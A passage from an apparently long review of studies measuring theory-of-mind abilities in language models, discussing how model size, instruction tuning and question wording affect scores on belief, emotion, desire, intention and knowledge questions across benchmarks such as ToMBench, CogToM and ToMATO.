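All three ranges exclude zero, so larger models and tuned models did better. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't state the scale of the estimates, but the software they used defaults to log-odds for this kind of regression, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On that scale, if a small model got 50% right, a comparable medium model would get about 56% and a large one about 61%. Tuning would raise a base model from 50% to about 53%.

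These estimates don't fully separate size from generation, because the regression treats Llama 2 and Llama 3 as one family. The medium Llama models are all from the 2023 generation, while the large ones include Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, so part of the gain from medium to large may come from newer training. Only Llama and Qwen have models in the large band. OLMo and Mistral have only small ones in this study, so they provide no evidence about the difference between bands.

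The estimates also pool theory-of-mind datasets with pragmatics datasets. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two after allowing for the properties of the models. That makes it reasonable to pool them, but it doesn't show that model size improves accuracy equally on both.

In a further experiment on 20 of the models, the researchers looked for units inside each network that responded differently to stories about mental states and to control stories, and switched off up to 1% of all units. Accuracy on theory-of-mind questions fell, but the size of the drop did not differ clearly between small, medium and large models. Larger models therefore don't seem to depend more on such units than smaller ones. The ranges are wide, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

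### One test of false and true beliefs

Two other studies from 2026 measured how model size affects accuracy on beliefs alone, and both used the same 192 short passages. In one of the 12 underlying stories, Ed puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study, and Seana later moves the keys to the study. In half of the versions Ed watches her do it, so he has a true belief about where the keys are. In the other half he doesn't see it, so his belief is false.

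The passage then stops mid-sentence, at either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The researchers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "hall" or "study" as the next word, so chance is 50%. The versions also vary which room the text mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model can't score well just by choosing the most recent one.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the passages to 41 open-weight models from five families. The models averaged 56.4% and the best scored 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for the 613 people who had taken the test for an earlier study. The models' accuracy rose significantly with their number of parameters, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect.

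This average has clear exceptions. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored highest, ahead of OLMo 2 32B. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, Llama 3 70B did best with 73.4%, and the tuned version of Mixtral did worst with 57.8%. The regression also didn't control for family, so if the families with larger models also had better training, some of the benefit of that training would appear as an effect of size.

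*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models from six families. Its regression comes closest to comparing sizes within a single release, because it allowed each release its own starting level and counted Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 separately. Each additional billion parameters added an estimated 0.05 to the log-odds of a correct answer, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.07.

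A model that gets 50% right has odds of 1 to 1, or log-odds of 0. Ten billion more parameters add 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Odds of 1.65 to 1 are a probability of 1.65 ÷ 2.65, so the larger model should get about 62% right. The ends of the range give 60% and 67%. The same ten billion parameters would raise a model that already gets 80% right to only about 87%, because the same increase in log-odds adds fewer percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%.

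The rule can't be applied far beyond such examples. It gives the step from 1 to 2 billion parameters the same effect as the step from 69 to 70 billion, which is implausible. It also predicts that accuracy would rise from 50% for a 7-billion-parameter model to about 96% at 70 billion, while Trott and colleagues' estimate predicts a rise to 58%.

Much of this disagreement probably arises because the two estimates measure different things. Trott and colleagues' accuracy covers false and true beliefs together. Kouwenhoven and colleagues present 0.05 as a general effect, but they also found that larger models did worse on true beliefs. Taken together, their other estimates suggest that 0.05 is the effect for base models answering false-belief questions that use "thinks".

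A smaller complication is that mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kouwenhoven and colleagues list the larger of their two Qwen3 models at its total of 30 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active. A regression on active parameters would place it among the smallest models in the study.

### Why larger models lose on true beliefs

The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues report all four combinations of belief and wording for each size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of the main training stage, before any tuning. Each of the four middle columns covers 48 passages, and the last column gives their average.

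| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 51.6 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 | 72.9 |

As models grow from 7 to 32 billion parameters, their average accuracy on false beliefs rises from 30% to 91%, but on true beliefs it falls from 84% to 55%. Accuracy over the whole test rises by about 16 points. A test with only false beliefs would show a gain of about 60 points, almost four times as large.

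With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model names the room where the keys really are in all 48 true-belief passages, but also in 46 of the 48 false-belief ones. What Ed saw makes almost no difference to its answer, so its perfect score on the true-belief passages is little evidence that it tracks what he believes.

The 32-billion model's answers depend more on what Ed saw than the 7-billion model's do. With the same wording, the larger model names the original room in 83% of the false-belief passages and 25% of the true-belief ones, a difference of 58 points, compared with 4 for the smaller model. But it also chooses the original room more often overall, which raises its accuracy when Ed's belief is false and lowers it when his belief is true.

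Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from what the models have read. In a typical Sally-Anne story, the right answer is the object's original place. A larger model may learn this pattern more thoroughly and apply it to any story in which someone moves an object. They searched OLMo's training data and ruled out these exact passages, but the data could still contain many similar stories. Testing this explanation properly would require training a model on text without any such stories.

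The word "thinks" pushes the answer in the same direction. A speaker who knows that the keys are in the study, and that Ed knows it too, would naturally say "Ed knows the keys are in the study". Saying "Ed thinks" instead hints that he may be wrong, a kind of hint linguists call an anti-presupposition. A model trained on a lot of ordinary text could learn that what follows "thinks" often differs from the facts, and so favour the room where the keys no longer are.

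Answering with the object's original location is right when Ed missed the move and wrong when he watched it. OLMo 2 13B gets 90% of true-belief passages right with "goes to get" but only 19% with "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues' estimates across all the families imply that replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" would lower a typical base model's accuracy on false beliefs from 50% to about 25% and raise its accuracy on true beliefs from 50% to about 72%.

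They also tested the effect of the word by changing a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity of OLMo 2 7B Instruct on pairs of passages that differed only in the wording, and subtracted one from the other to get what they call a think vector. Adding this vector while the model read a "goes to get" passage raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it while the model read "thinks" passages about true beliefs raised accuracy. They built the vector for each story from the other 11, so it could not contain that story's answer. This is good evidence that the wording itself changes the answer, at least in this model.

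Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, who were also more likely to choose the original room after "thinks". The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. People responded much more strongly than any model to whether the character had seen the move.

The two studies disagree about whether the bias grows with size. Trott and colleagues found a significantly stronger effect of "thinks" in larger models, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at every size. They also disagree about the OLMo 2 models. The 32-billion-parameter model is nearly nine points ahead of the 13-billion one in the table above, but the smaller model scored higher in Trott and colleagues' test. Both studies used the same passages, so small choices of method can evidently reverse the order of two models. Trott and colleagues tested versions that had gone through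 a later stage of training, and they calculated a word's probability slightly differently.

The loss on true beliefs also affects how to interpret the 48-model study, whose datasets include many false-belief questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues used only the false-belief questions from ToMi, so a general tendency to choose the original place would raise the score there. The same tendency would not help on BigToM, because they counted an answer as correct only if the model got both the false-belief and the true-belief version right. They pooled the results, so it is unclear how much of the gain from size comes from questions where this tendency would help.

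### What tuning changes

Instruction tuning seems to help a little on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small benefit. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did too, and their estimate of 0.33 in log-odds would raise a score from 50% to about 58%. Trott and colleagues, however, found no significant effect.

Tuned models may score below people because finishing a sentence is an unnatural task for a model trained to answer questions. Trott and colleagues checked this by presenting the same passages as questions to 21 tuned models, in the format used in each model's training. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve, so the format explains little of the gap between models and people.

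Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the effect of tuning also depends on the kind of question. Instruction tuning partly corrected the models' weakness on false-belief questions worded with "goes to get". Training for reasoning made that weakness worse and lowered accuracy on true beliefs, but it improved accuracy on false-belief questions worded with "thinks". The researchers only compared the probabilities of two words, which gave the models no chance to reason in writing, so these results don't show that reasoning itself lowers accuracy.

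The effect of tuning also depended on model size. Among the OLMo 2 models, tuning somewhat improved the smaller models' accuracy on false beliefs. The largest model improved least on false beliefs and became considerably less accurate on true beliefs. Comparing tuned models of different sizes can therefore give a different result from comparing their base versions.

### An earlier study of nested beliefs

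An older comparison suggested a much larger effect of tuning. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested five models on beliefs nested several layers deep. They count the reader's own thought as the first order, so an ordinary Sally-Anne question is second-order and a belief about a belief is third-order. Their test has seven stories of about 200 words. Each story comes with ten true-or-false statements about mental states, from the second order to the sixth, and ten statements of similar length about plain facts.

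Comparing Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM is an unusually clean test of instruction tuning, because both have 540 billion parameters and the same original training, but only Flan-PaLM is instruction-tuned. PaLM got 59% of the mental-state statements right and Flan-PaLM got 84%.

But Flan-PaLM's advantage was even bigger on the factual statements, where it got 93.6% and PaLM got 59.6%, so the gain was not specific to theory of mind. PaLM was also much more likely to answer "true" when the question mentioned "true" before "false". It evidently had trouble with the true-or-false format, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it could follow what the characters believed.

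The study is much weaker evidence about the effect of size. Street and colleagues conclude that larger models do better, because the two best, GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, were also the two largest. But OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, and the models came from two companies that trained them differently. LaMDA, with 35 billion parameters, answered "true" to every statement and so scored 50%. GPT-3.5, with 175 billion parameters and instruction tuning, scored 52%, which is no better than chance.

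Street and colleagues suggested that the potential for theory of mind might appear between 175 and 540 billion parameters, and that models might need tuning to bring it out. That now looks wrong for simple beliefs, since OLMo 2 13B scored 74.5% on Trott and colleagues' test without tuning. It could still hold for deeply nested beliefs, which Trott and colleagues did not test.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each order for the two best models and for adults.

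| Order | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 79 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 | 77 | 82 | 98 |
| 6 | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| All | 84 | 89 | 90 |

The difference between GPT-4 and adults at the sixth order was not statistically significant, although Street and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 scored higher. Each order has only 14 different statements, which they gave to the models in four formats. More than 29,000 adults each judged one statement, and the adult score is the share of statements that the majority judged correctly. A majority is usually more accurate than its individual members, so GPT-4's 89% may well be better than an average adult would do.

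The preprint claimed that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity for ToM". The abstract of the 2026 journal version instead suggests that the linguistic abilities of large models may support more complex inferences. This later claim is easier to defend with evidence from five models and seven stories.

### The other kinds of mental state

The only controlled estimate of the effect of model size in these studies is for simple beliefs about where an object is. The studies include no separate estimate for emotions, desires, intentions, percepts, knowledge or non-literal communication.

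Tsvilodub and colleagues labelled their theory-of-mind datasets with the seven ATOMS categories and used the labels to predict which datasets would be harder for the models, but they did not estimate the effect of model size within each category. Most of the datasets involve beliefs. Desires appear only in parts of one benchmark, OpenToM, and knowledge only in one set of questions that also covers beliefs and percepts. The percept label mostly marks stories about moved objects, so results under it don't show whether a larger model is better at working out what someone sees from the other side of a table.

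The evidence that larger models score higher is a little stronger for non-literal communication. Average accuracy on the pragmatics datasets rose with model size, and these datasets include questions on irony, metaphor, humour, deceit and sarcasm. But they also include questions about presuppositions and about where an object is, and the average combines them all.

The effect of size may differ between kinds of mental state. Mixtral leads Mistral-7B by a wide margin on Intentions but trails it by a wider one on Knowledge, though this hint comes from only one pair of models, tested only in English. Tong and colleagues have already run the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 pairs on all 46 CogToM tasks and plotted the results. Publishing those scores as numbers would allow a first comparison of how much size helps with each kind of mental state.

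## In which categories do models do well, and where do they differ most?

Recent models do well on most questions about emotions, desires and non-literal communication, and they differ most on beliefs. On CogToM, most of the 22 models' scores in the first three categories are between 80% and 95%, while their scores for beliefs vary widely. But a high category score can hide a kind of question that many models get wrong, and the order of difficulty changes from one test to another.

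The table gives baseline English ToMBench scores from 2023 for models that answered without step-by-step prompting. Of the ten models, GPT-4-1106 scored highest and ChatGLM3-6B lowest in all five categories. The students took the test in Chinese.

| Category | ChatGLM3-6B | Best model other than GPT-4 | GPT-4-1106 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 42.2 | 65.8 | 75.7 | about 86 |
| Desires | 40.7 | 60.7 | 69.7 | about 80 |
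| Intentions | 35.9 | 64.1 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| Beliefs | 44.5 | 61.4 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| Non-literal communication | 38.5 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-4-1106 led the best model outside the GPT-4 line by 21 points on both Beliefs and Intentions, 12 or 13 on Non-literal communication, and 9 or 10 on Emotions and Desires. The lead on Beliefs is more dependable than the lead on Intentions, because the older GPT-4-0613 also led on Beliefs, by 15 points, but by only 2 on Intentions.

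### Emotions

In one CogToM story, a teacher reads out the grammar mistakes in Yifan's essay and the class laughs. Yifan laughs along and calls his writing a mess. The model has to say what he really feels (sad) and why he hides it. GPT-5.1 got 96% of such hidden-emotion questions right, and even Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, got 71%.

The ToMBench results show a sharper contrast, between typical and atypical emotional reactions. In one story, a boy receives a bicycle for his birthday, and the model must choose his emotion from embarrassed, happy, disappointed and regretful. With no other information, the answer is happy. In the atypical version, he had been hoping for a computer or a new game, so the answer is disappointed.

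The students scored 93% on typical reactions and 94% on atypical ones. In English, the ten models scored between 71% and 94% on the typical questions, but only between 23% and 56% on the atypical ones. The two versions of GPT-4 got 49% and 55% of the atypical questions right in English, and 63% and 64% in Chinese. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 did just as well, with 56% in English and 64% in Chinese, so GPT-4 showed no improvement over it here, despite its large gain on beliefs.

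A model that has learned that presents make children happy would get the typical question right and the atypical one wrong, even though the atypical version states what the boy wanted. This is only the most likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues don't report which wrong options the models chose.

CogToM doesn't show whether newer models have overcome this problem, because its atypical questions are different. In its printed example, a girl wins a singing competition, then lowers her head and clutches her clothes. The model has to explain her discomfort, and the right option is that she worries a friend will be jealous or disappointed. The story already shows the unexpected emotion, so the model doesn't have to predict it. To find out whether newer models can predict such an emotion, researchers would have to give them the ToMBench question.

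Some other emotion questions have debatable answers. On questions about how people regulate their emotions, the students scored only 70% and the two GPT-4 versions scored 50% to 55%. A similar question in CogToM asks what a girl will do to stay calm when she sees two classmates exchange glances and walk towards her. The answer marked correct is to imagine that they want to make friends, but talking to her best friend or concentrating on the swing would also be reasonable. A low score on such questions is weak evidence that a model fails to understand emotions.

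### Desires

CogToM's easiest and hardest desire tasks are about 35 points apart. The 22 models average about 95% on the easiest, Multiple Desires, in which a character's plan is interrupted and the model must say what the character does next. For example, Tom finds some money and is thinking about how to spend it when his aunt asks him to help pick apples. Afterwards he goes to the shop.

The models average only about 60% on the Yummy-yucky Task, which psychologists designed for children aged 14 and 18 months. In this task, Ayaka enjoys only the broccoli, and "you", who love cookies and dislike broccoli, must give her more food. Two annotators checked each question and agreed on every answer.

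Mixtral fell from nearly 100% on Multiple Desires to about 65% here. Llama-2-7B scored below 20% and Qwen-7B-Chat 5%, while random guessing would give 25%. Scores that far below chance mean that something in the question draws the models to a wrong option, probably the food that "you" like. If so, these models answer from the preference the question assigns to them instead of Ayaka's.

Tong and colleagues point out that Qwen-7B-Chat did far better on hidden emotions, which children come to understand much later. They suggest a broader explanation, that models learn social patterns from text but lack the basis in perception and bodily experience that children have. This may help to explain other results, but it fits this task poorly because Ayaka says aloud what she thinks of each food, so a model needs no experience of tasting anything. One test would be to give the liking for cookies to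 a third character instead of "you". If accuracy rose sharply, the difficulty would lie in setting aside an assigned preference.

The newest models probably do much better than the average. When GPT-5.1 drafted the Yummy-yucky questions, its proposed answers matched the annotators' every time. Drafting a question with its answer is easier than answering someone else's question, but a model that reliably confused the two preferences would have made some mistakes.

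GPT-5.1 made more mistakes on persuasion. The annotators agreed on every persuasion question, but GPT-5.1's proposed answer matched theirs on only 83%. The story about a girl whose father thinks amusement parks are too noisy shows why these questions are hard. In the answer key, she looks up evidence that parks now reduce noise, but another option, suggesting a weekday visit when the park is quieter, also answers his objection.

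Persuasion was also hard in ToMBench, where students got 70% right and the two GPT-4 versions got between 53% and 65%, depending on the language. Students also scored 70% on differing desires. In the example question for that task, an outdoor enthusiast invites a quiet librarian out for the weekend, and the model must answer where he plans to take her. It isn't obvious whether he would choose a hike or the library. This ambiguity helps explain why Desires had both the lowest student score of the five categories and the narrowest spread between models, since better models have less room to outscore weaker ones when the best answer is a matter of opinion.

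The Desires scores are also less exact than they look. For some models, the category score that Chen and colleagues report differs by two or three points from the average of their scores for the four abilities.

### Intentions

Many intention questions ask what someone really means. In CogToM, a student buys a cheap roast chicken during an outbreak of bird flu, and the woman behind him asks whether he has seen the news. She is hinting that the chicken may not be safe.

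A harder task tests whether models can distinguish what someone intends from what happens. A doctor asks Xiao Wang to add a fluid to a patient's infusion. The four options vary the fluid, label and outcome, and the model must choose the one in which the harm he intended differs from the harm he caused. In the correct option, he reads a label warning of a fatal overdose and adds the fluid anyway, but it is only saline and the patient is fine. Tong and colleagues list this among the tasks on which accuracy is well below that on other tasks in the same category. They plot the scores for Intentions but don't give the numbers, so the spread among recent models can't be compared precisely with the spread in other categories.

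Of the five categories in the 2023 results, Intentions had the widest range of scores, from 35.9% to 84.7% in English. That range depends heavily on two sets of 20 questions each, one on predicting what someone will do next and one on completing an action that failed. Between June and November 2023, GPT-4 went from 10 to 17 right answers on the first set and from 9 to 15 on the second. Those 13 extra right answers account for about 16 of the 19 percentage points it gained on Intentions.

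Mixtral's 12-point lead over Mistral-7B on Intentions has the same problem, so it is weak evidence about size. Nearly all of the lead comes from the 20 prediction questions, of which Mixtral got 17 right and Mistral-7B got 8. The differences on the other abilities almost cancel out.

Scores for explaining why people did or said something are steadier because they are based on 260 questions. The two GPT-4 versions scored 79% and 84% in English, the other eight models between 39% and 68%, and the students 96.5%. GPT-4 was 12 to 16 points ahead of the next model, which is a large lead but smaller than its lead in the category score.

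### Beliefs

Belief questions are much harder when they are about what one person thinks another person thinks. In a CogToM story, Anna spills water on Joe's shirt and leaves to find tissues. Joe then dries the shirt with a handkerchief while Anna watches through a crack in the door. The question is what Joe thinks Anna believes about the shirt. The correct answer is that he thinks she believes it is still wet, because he doesn't know she was watching.

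The table breaks down the English Belief scores from ToMBench. The middle columns show the range for the eight models other than GPT-4 and the scores of the two GPT-4 versions, with the older version first.

| Belief ability | Eight other models | GPT-4-0613 and GPT-4-1106 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected contents | 39.0 to 63.0 | 71.0, 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Changed location | 46.0 to 82.5 | 88.5, 91.0 | 97.0 |
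| Mistaken identity | 40.0 to 80.0 | 87.5, 90.0 | 100 |
| Second-order beliefs | 23.0 to 48.5 | 80.5, 91.0 | 81.0 |
| Beliefs and actions or emotions | 42.3 to 59.9 | 80.3, 78.2 | 94.4 |
| Broken sequences | 39.0 to 56.0 | 49.0, 64.0 | 81.0 |

GPT-4 did much better than every other model of 2023 on questions about second-order beliefs. The weaker of its two versions scored 32 points higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, the next best model. The set has 200 questions, so a few lucky answers can't explain that gap. Llama 2, Baichuan2, Mistral-7B and Mixtral all scored within four points of the 25% expected from guessing. In Chinese, the two GPT-4 versions scored 88.0% and 97.5%, and the best other model scored 55.5%.

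Other models came much closer to GPT-4 on changed locations, where Qwen-14B scored 82.5%. But some of those questions don't require understanding beliefs. In the printed example, Li Lei moves a sweatshirt to a handbag while Han Meimei is away, and the question is where the sweatshirt is now. A model can answer that from the story's last sentence. Scores on the changed-locations and unexpected-contents sets therefore probably overstate how well the weaker models understand beliefs.

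GPT-4 had no clear lead on broken sequences. These questions, also from the birthday story, ask why the boy is disappointed with his bicycle. He might have wanted a computer, or he might fear that his classmates will laugh at him, and the reason isn't clear from the story. ToMBench counts these as belief questions, although they have little in common with the sweatshirt story.

The newer models in CogToM still differ widely on Beliefs, with the strongest well ahead of those in the middle. Tong and colleagues found that models were "about 15%" (presumably percentage points) less accurate on second-order stories like Joe and Anna's, and on the Unexpected Outcome Task, than on first-order tasks.

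People find the second-order stories harder than the Unexpected Outcome Task, the moved-object story with an extra move. The annotators gave the same answer to 72% of the questions in the second-order stories and 99% in the Unexpected Outcome Task. Some of the models' errors on the second-order stories may therefore reflect questions that confuse people too. Confusing questions don't explain the errors on the extra move, which people follow easily.

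### Non-literal communication

These questions ask why someone says something that isn't literally true. In one CogToM story, two people see Ms Tang leave the barber with her hair cut much too short, and one says that she must have had a fight with a lawn mower. The right answer is that he is joking to make his friend laugh. The other stories involve sarcasm, selfish lies, white lies, honest mistakes and faux pas.

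GPT-4-1106 did well on nearly all of these in English. It correctly answered 92.5% of the ToMBench questions about humour, 88.5% of those about sarcasm and at least 80% of those about each kind of lie or mistake. Its lowest score was 75.0%, on faux pas, where the students scored only 80.4%.

GPT-4-1106 scored 84.0% for the category in English but 72.8% on the same questions in Chinese. Its score fell by 20 points on humour and almost 29 on honest mistakes, such as a boy telling his grandmother that he has watered her flowers because he has forgotten that he didn't. The students, who scored 89.0%, answered in Chinese, so the model's Chinese score is the fairer comparison. The older GPT-4-0613 scored about 81% in both languages.

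The question format inflates faux pas scores. For a story about a composition competition, the four questions are whether anyone said something inappropriate, which sentence it was, who won the competition, and whether the speaker knew how much the other child had wanted to win. The first and last have only two options, and the third tests only whether the model has read the story.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a model got all four questions about a story right, which random guessing would achieve for about one story in 64. In English, GPT-4-1106 fell from 75.0% on single questions to 34.3% on whole stories, and Llama-2-13B fell from 58.4% to 7.1%. The students also fell, from 80.4% to 47.1%. GPT-4-1106 scored about 1.3 times as high as Llama-2-13B on single questions but almost 5 times as high on whole stories. Llama-2-13B had looked moderately good on single questions even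 though it rarely got all four right.

### The order in other tests

If models really find some mental states easier than others, the order of difficulty should be similar on a different test. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations instead of stories. To create them, two copies of Llama-3-70B-Instruct played characters with different goals and personalities. Before each remark, the speaker wrote a thought that the other character couldn't see, beginning with words such as "I want" or "I feel".

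A question asks what a character was thinking at a given point in a conversation. The correct option is the thought from that moment, and the wrong ones are thoughts the same character had at other points. Second-order questions work the same way, using thoughts such as what one character believes the other wants. The benchmark has about 5,400 questions.

The table gives the average accuracy of the nine models tested, calculated from their individual scores, next to the accuracy of people recruited online.

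| Mental state | First-order, models | First-order, people | Second-order, models | Second-order, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 77.3 | 93.8 | 63.8 | 84.4 |
| Intentions | 71.6 | 96.9 | 58.4 | 93.8 |
| Emotions | 69.1 | 93.8 | 62.2 | 81.2 |
| Beliefs | 68.8 | 87.5 | 55.9 | 87.5 |

The categories rank differently in ToMATO than in ToMBench. Desires were the hardest of the five categories for the average ToMBench model in English, but they are the easiest of the four in ToMATO. Emotions were easier than intentions and beliefs in ToMBench but not on ToMATO's first-order questions, though they rank second on its second-order ones. Knowledge, the only other category in both tests, is the hardest in ToMBench and on ToMATO's first-order questions.

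The unusual spread on beliefs doesn't recur in ToMATO either. On first-order questions, the best and worst models are 29 points apart on beliefs, about the same as on desires and intentions. On second-order questions, the gap is widest for desires, at 36 points, compared with 32 for beliefs. None of the nine models is as strong as the top models in CogToM, so ToMATO might show a different pattern among newer models.

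Shinoda and colleagues note that children also understand desires before beliefs. But the desire questions in their test could be easier for a reason unrelated to mental states. They checked one such reason by testing a rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the question. It got 32% right on first-order desires and 41% on beliefs, so shared words can't explain why desires are easier.

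The averages don't show a gap on second-order misunderstandings, where one character misreads the other and the model must identify the mistaken impression. The best model matched people on mistaken impressions of emotions, at 72%, but the best model scored only 57% on mistaken impressions of intentions, compared with 78% for people. People answered only 32 questions in each set, so one answer changes their score by about three points, which is too little to explain a 21-point gap.

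The test may favour some models. Llama-3-70B wrote the conversations and the correct answers, and GPT-4o mini helped decide which questions to keep. Any such bias matters more for ranking the models than for comparing mental states, because the same two models were involved for every mental state.

Specialised emotion tests contain no belief questions, so they can't show whether models find emotions easier than beliefs. Tong and colleagues report that *EmoBench* (2024) covers all nine of CogToM's emotion abilities and none from the other categories. Such tests can show whether models still differ when the emotion questions become harder. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) asked models to rate how intensely characters in a dialogue feel various emotions, and its 60 questions separated a wide range of models from that period. A model may therefore recognise that someone is sad, as multiple-choice tests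 require, but misjudge the intensity of the sadness.

### Why some categories look easier

Chen and colleagues attribute the high emotion scores to the many published emotion datasets, which probably gave models plenty of practice. This explanation fits the results on typical reactions well. But the practice helped little with the question about the boy who didn't want a bicycle, which suggests that it mainly taught models which emotion usually goes with which event.

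They give a similar explanation for GPT-4's success on false beliefs, which is that the stories follow a strict template and models have probably seen many like them. GPT-4-1106 scored 88.2% in English and 90.8% in Chinese on the False Belief Task as a whole, while the students scored 86.8%. The drop on CogToM's version with an extra move supports this explanation, because the extra move changes the template only slightly and people still find the task easy. But the extra move also gives a model more to keep track of, so memorised patterns may not be the only cause.

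Familiarity alone can't explain why GPT-4 was so far ahead, though. The other 2023 models must have trained on Sally-Anne stories too, but most scored little better than chance on second-order beliefs. Either GPT-4 had seen far more second-order examples, or it learned more from similar ones.

The explanation from yes-or-no questions is easier to check. Chen and colleagues use it for faux pas, but most of the other non-literal questions also come in pairs, one with two options and one with four. On a rough count, blind guessing would score about 36% on Non-literal communication and about 27% on both Emotions and Beliefs. In English, the ten models averaged 61.9% on Non-literal communication, 60.1% on Emotions and 58.0% on Beliefs.

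Subtracting chance from each average and dividing by the distance between chance and 100% gives the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the models achieved. This share is about 40% for Non-literal communication, or (61.9 − 36) ÷ (100 − 36), compared with about 45% for Emotions and about 42% for Beliefs. Non-literal communication has the highest average of the three but the lowest share, so its apparent ease in ToMBench comes largely from the number of answer options.

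CogToM always offers four options, so the number of options can't explain its high scores for non-literal questions, but the choice of tasks may. Four of its six belief tasks are new to language-model testing, compared with one of its seven non-literal tasks and none of its nine emotion tasks. Since most models score close to 100% on the older tasks, some of the difference between categories comes from how new their tasks are. Tong and colleagues could check how much by comparing the categories on the older tasks alone, where the belief questions would be mostly ordinary stories about moved objects and misleading labels.

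## Which questions have stayed near chance, and does any model escape?

Models have done worst on two kinds of question: what a character could be imitating if it has never heard of birds or flowers, and how a scene looks from elsewhere in the room. Nearly every model that answered the first kind in English without reasoning scored at or below chance, but GPT-4o got most of the questions right once a prompt made it consider what the character knows. No published figure shows a model doing well on the second kind, though the only battery that includes such questions forbids written reasoning.

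The imitation questions belong to the Knowledge category, on which ToMBench's ten models averaged 34% in English, almost 20 points lower than on any other category. The category covers four abilities, called the knowledge links, which connect what people know to what they have seen, what others have told them, what they can pretend and what catches their attention. The table gives Chen and colleagues' English scores for models that answered without step-by-step prompting. Chance is 25% throughout.

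| Knowledge link | Eight other models | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing and knowing | 10.0 to 85.0 | 100 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Knowledge and pretend play | 6.7 to 23.3 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 93.3 |
| Information and knowledge | 23.5 to 42.5 | 44.0 | 49.0 | 75.5 |
| Knowledge and attention | 10.0 to 35.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 |

### Seeing leads to knowing

Both versions of GPT-4 did about as well as the students on questions such as whether Lilei knows where Xiaoli has moved the clothes. The other models' scores varied more on these questions than on those for any of ToMBench's other 30 abilities. Mistral-7B got 34 of the 40 right, more than either version of GPT-3.5, while Mixtral got 13. This gap accounts for 13 of the 15 points by which Mixtral trailed Mistral-7B on Knowledge.

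Baichuan2 got four right and Llama 2 got five, while guessing would get ten on average. In Chinese, ChatGLM3-6B got only one. The lowest scores may come from models reporting where the clothes are regardless of what Lilei saw, which would make every answer wrong. Lilei never learns about the move, so "does not know" is the right answer. If all 20 stories work this way, a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on that question without following who saw what.

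CogToM tests the same ability with objects that people recognise by combining two senses. In one story, you turn over a rain stick, a hollow stem full of seeds that sounds like rain, in front of a blind person and a deaf person. According to the answer key, the blind person thinks it is raining and the deaf person thinks you are practising a martial art. The 22 models averaged about 50% on this task. Tong and colleagues attribute the low scores to difficulty reasoning about what others perceive. But their two annotators chose the same answer on only 71% of the questions, and the expert who settled disagreements found faults in 28% of the drafts. Some of the models' errors probably come from questions with more than one sensible answer.

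### A robot that has never known of flowers

The pretend-play questions test whether a model understands that nobody can imitate something they don't know exists. One story is set on a space station with no plants, where a robot called Tinklo knows nothing about them. The station is full of machines and other robots. Tinklo sways from side to side and occasionally bends to the ground, and the story compares these movements to flowers swaying in the wind and people smelling flowers. The model must choose what Tinklo might be imitating:

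- sunflowers swaying in the wind
- a robot bending over to pick up objects
- a person smelling a rose
- a windmill with rotating blades

Tinklo can't be imitating the sunflowers or the person with the rose, because both involve plants. The windmill fits badly because its blades rotate, while Tinklo sways and bends. That leaves the robot, which is also something Tinklo could have seen on the station. The students got 28 of the 30 pretend-play questions right.

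GPT-4-0613 got only one of the 30 questions right. The probability of getting one or none right by random guessing is 0.75^30 + 30 × 0.25 × 0.75^29, or about 0.2%, so something evidently led the model to the wrong options. The other models did poorly too. Eight of them scored below chance, and GPT-4-1106 got eight questions right, when guessing would get 7.5 on average.

The answer options make such scores likely. In the question about Tinklo, two options nearly repeat the story's comparison. In the question about Tara, the robot in the undersea city, three of the four options are flying animals. A model that picks the option most like the movement will score below chance.

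Chen and colleagues looked for this habit in ChatGLM3-6B, which chose the sunflowers. They compared the ten words to which the model gave the most attention weight (a measure of how much it draws on each word) with ten words that a student considered important, and concluded that models rely on associations between words. The wrong answer is better evidence for this than the attention weights, which don't show what caused the answer and come from only one question and the weakest of the ten models.

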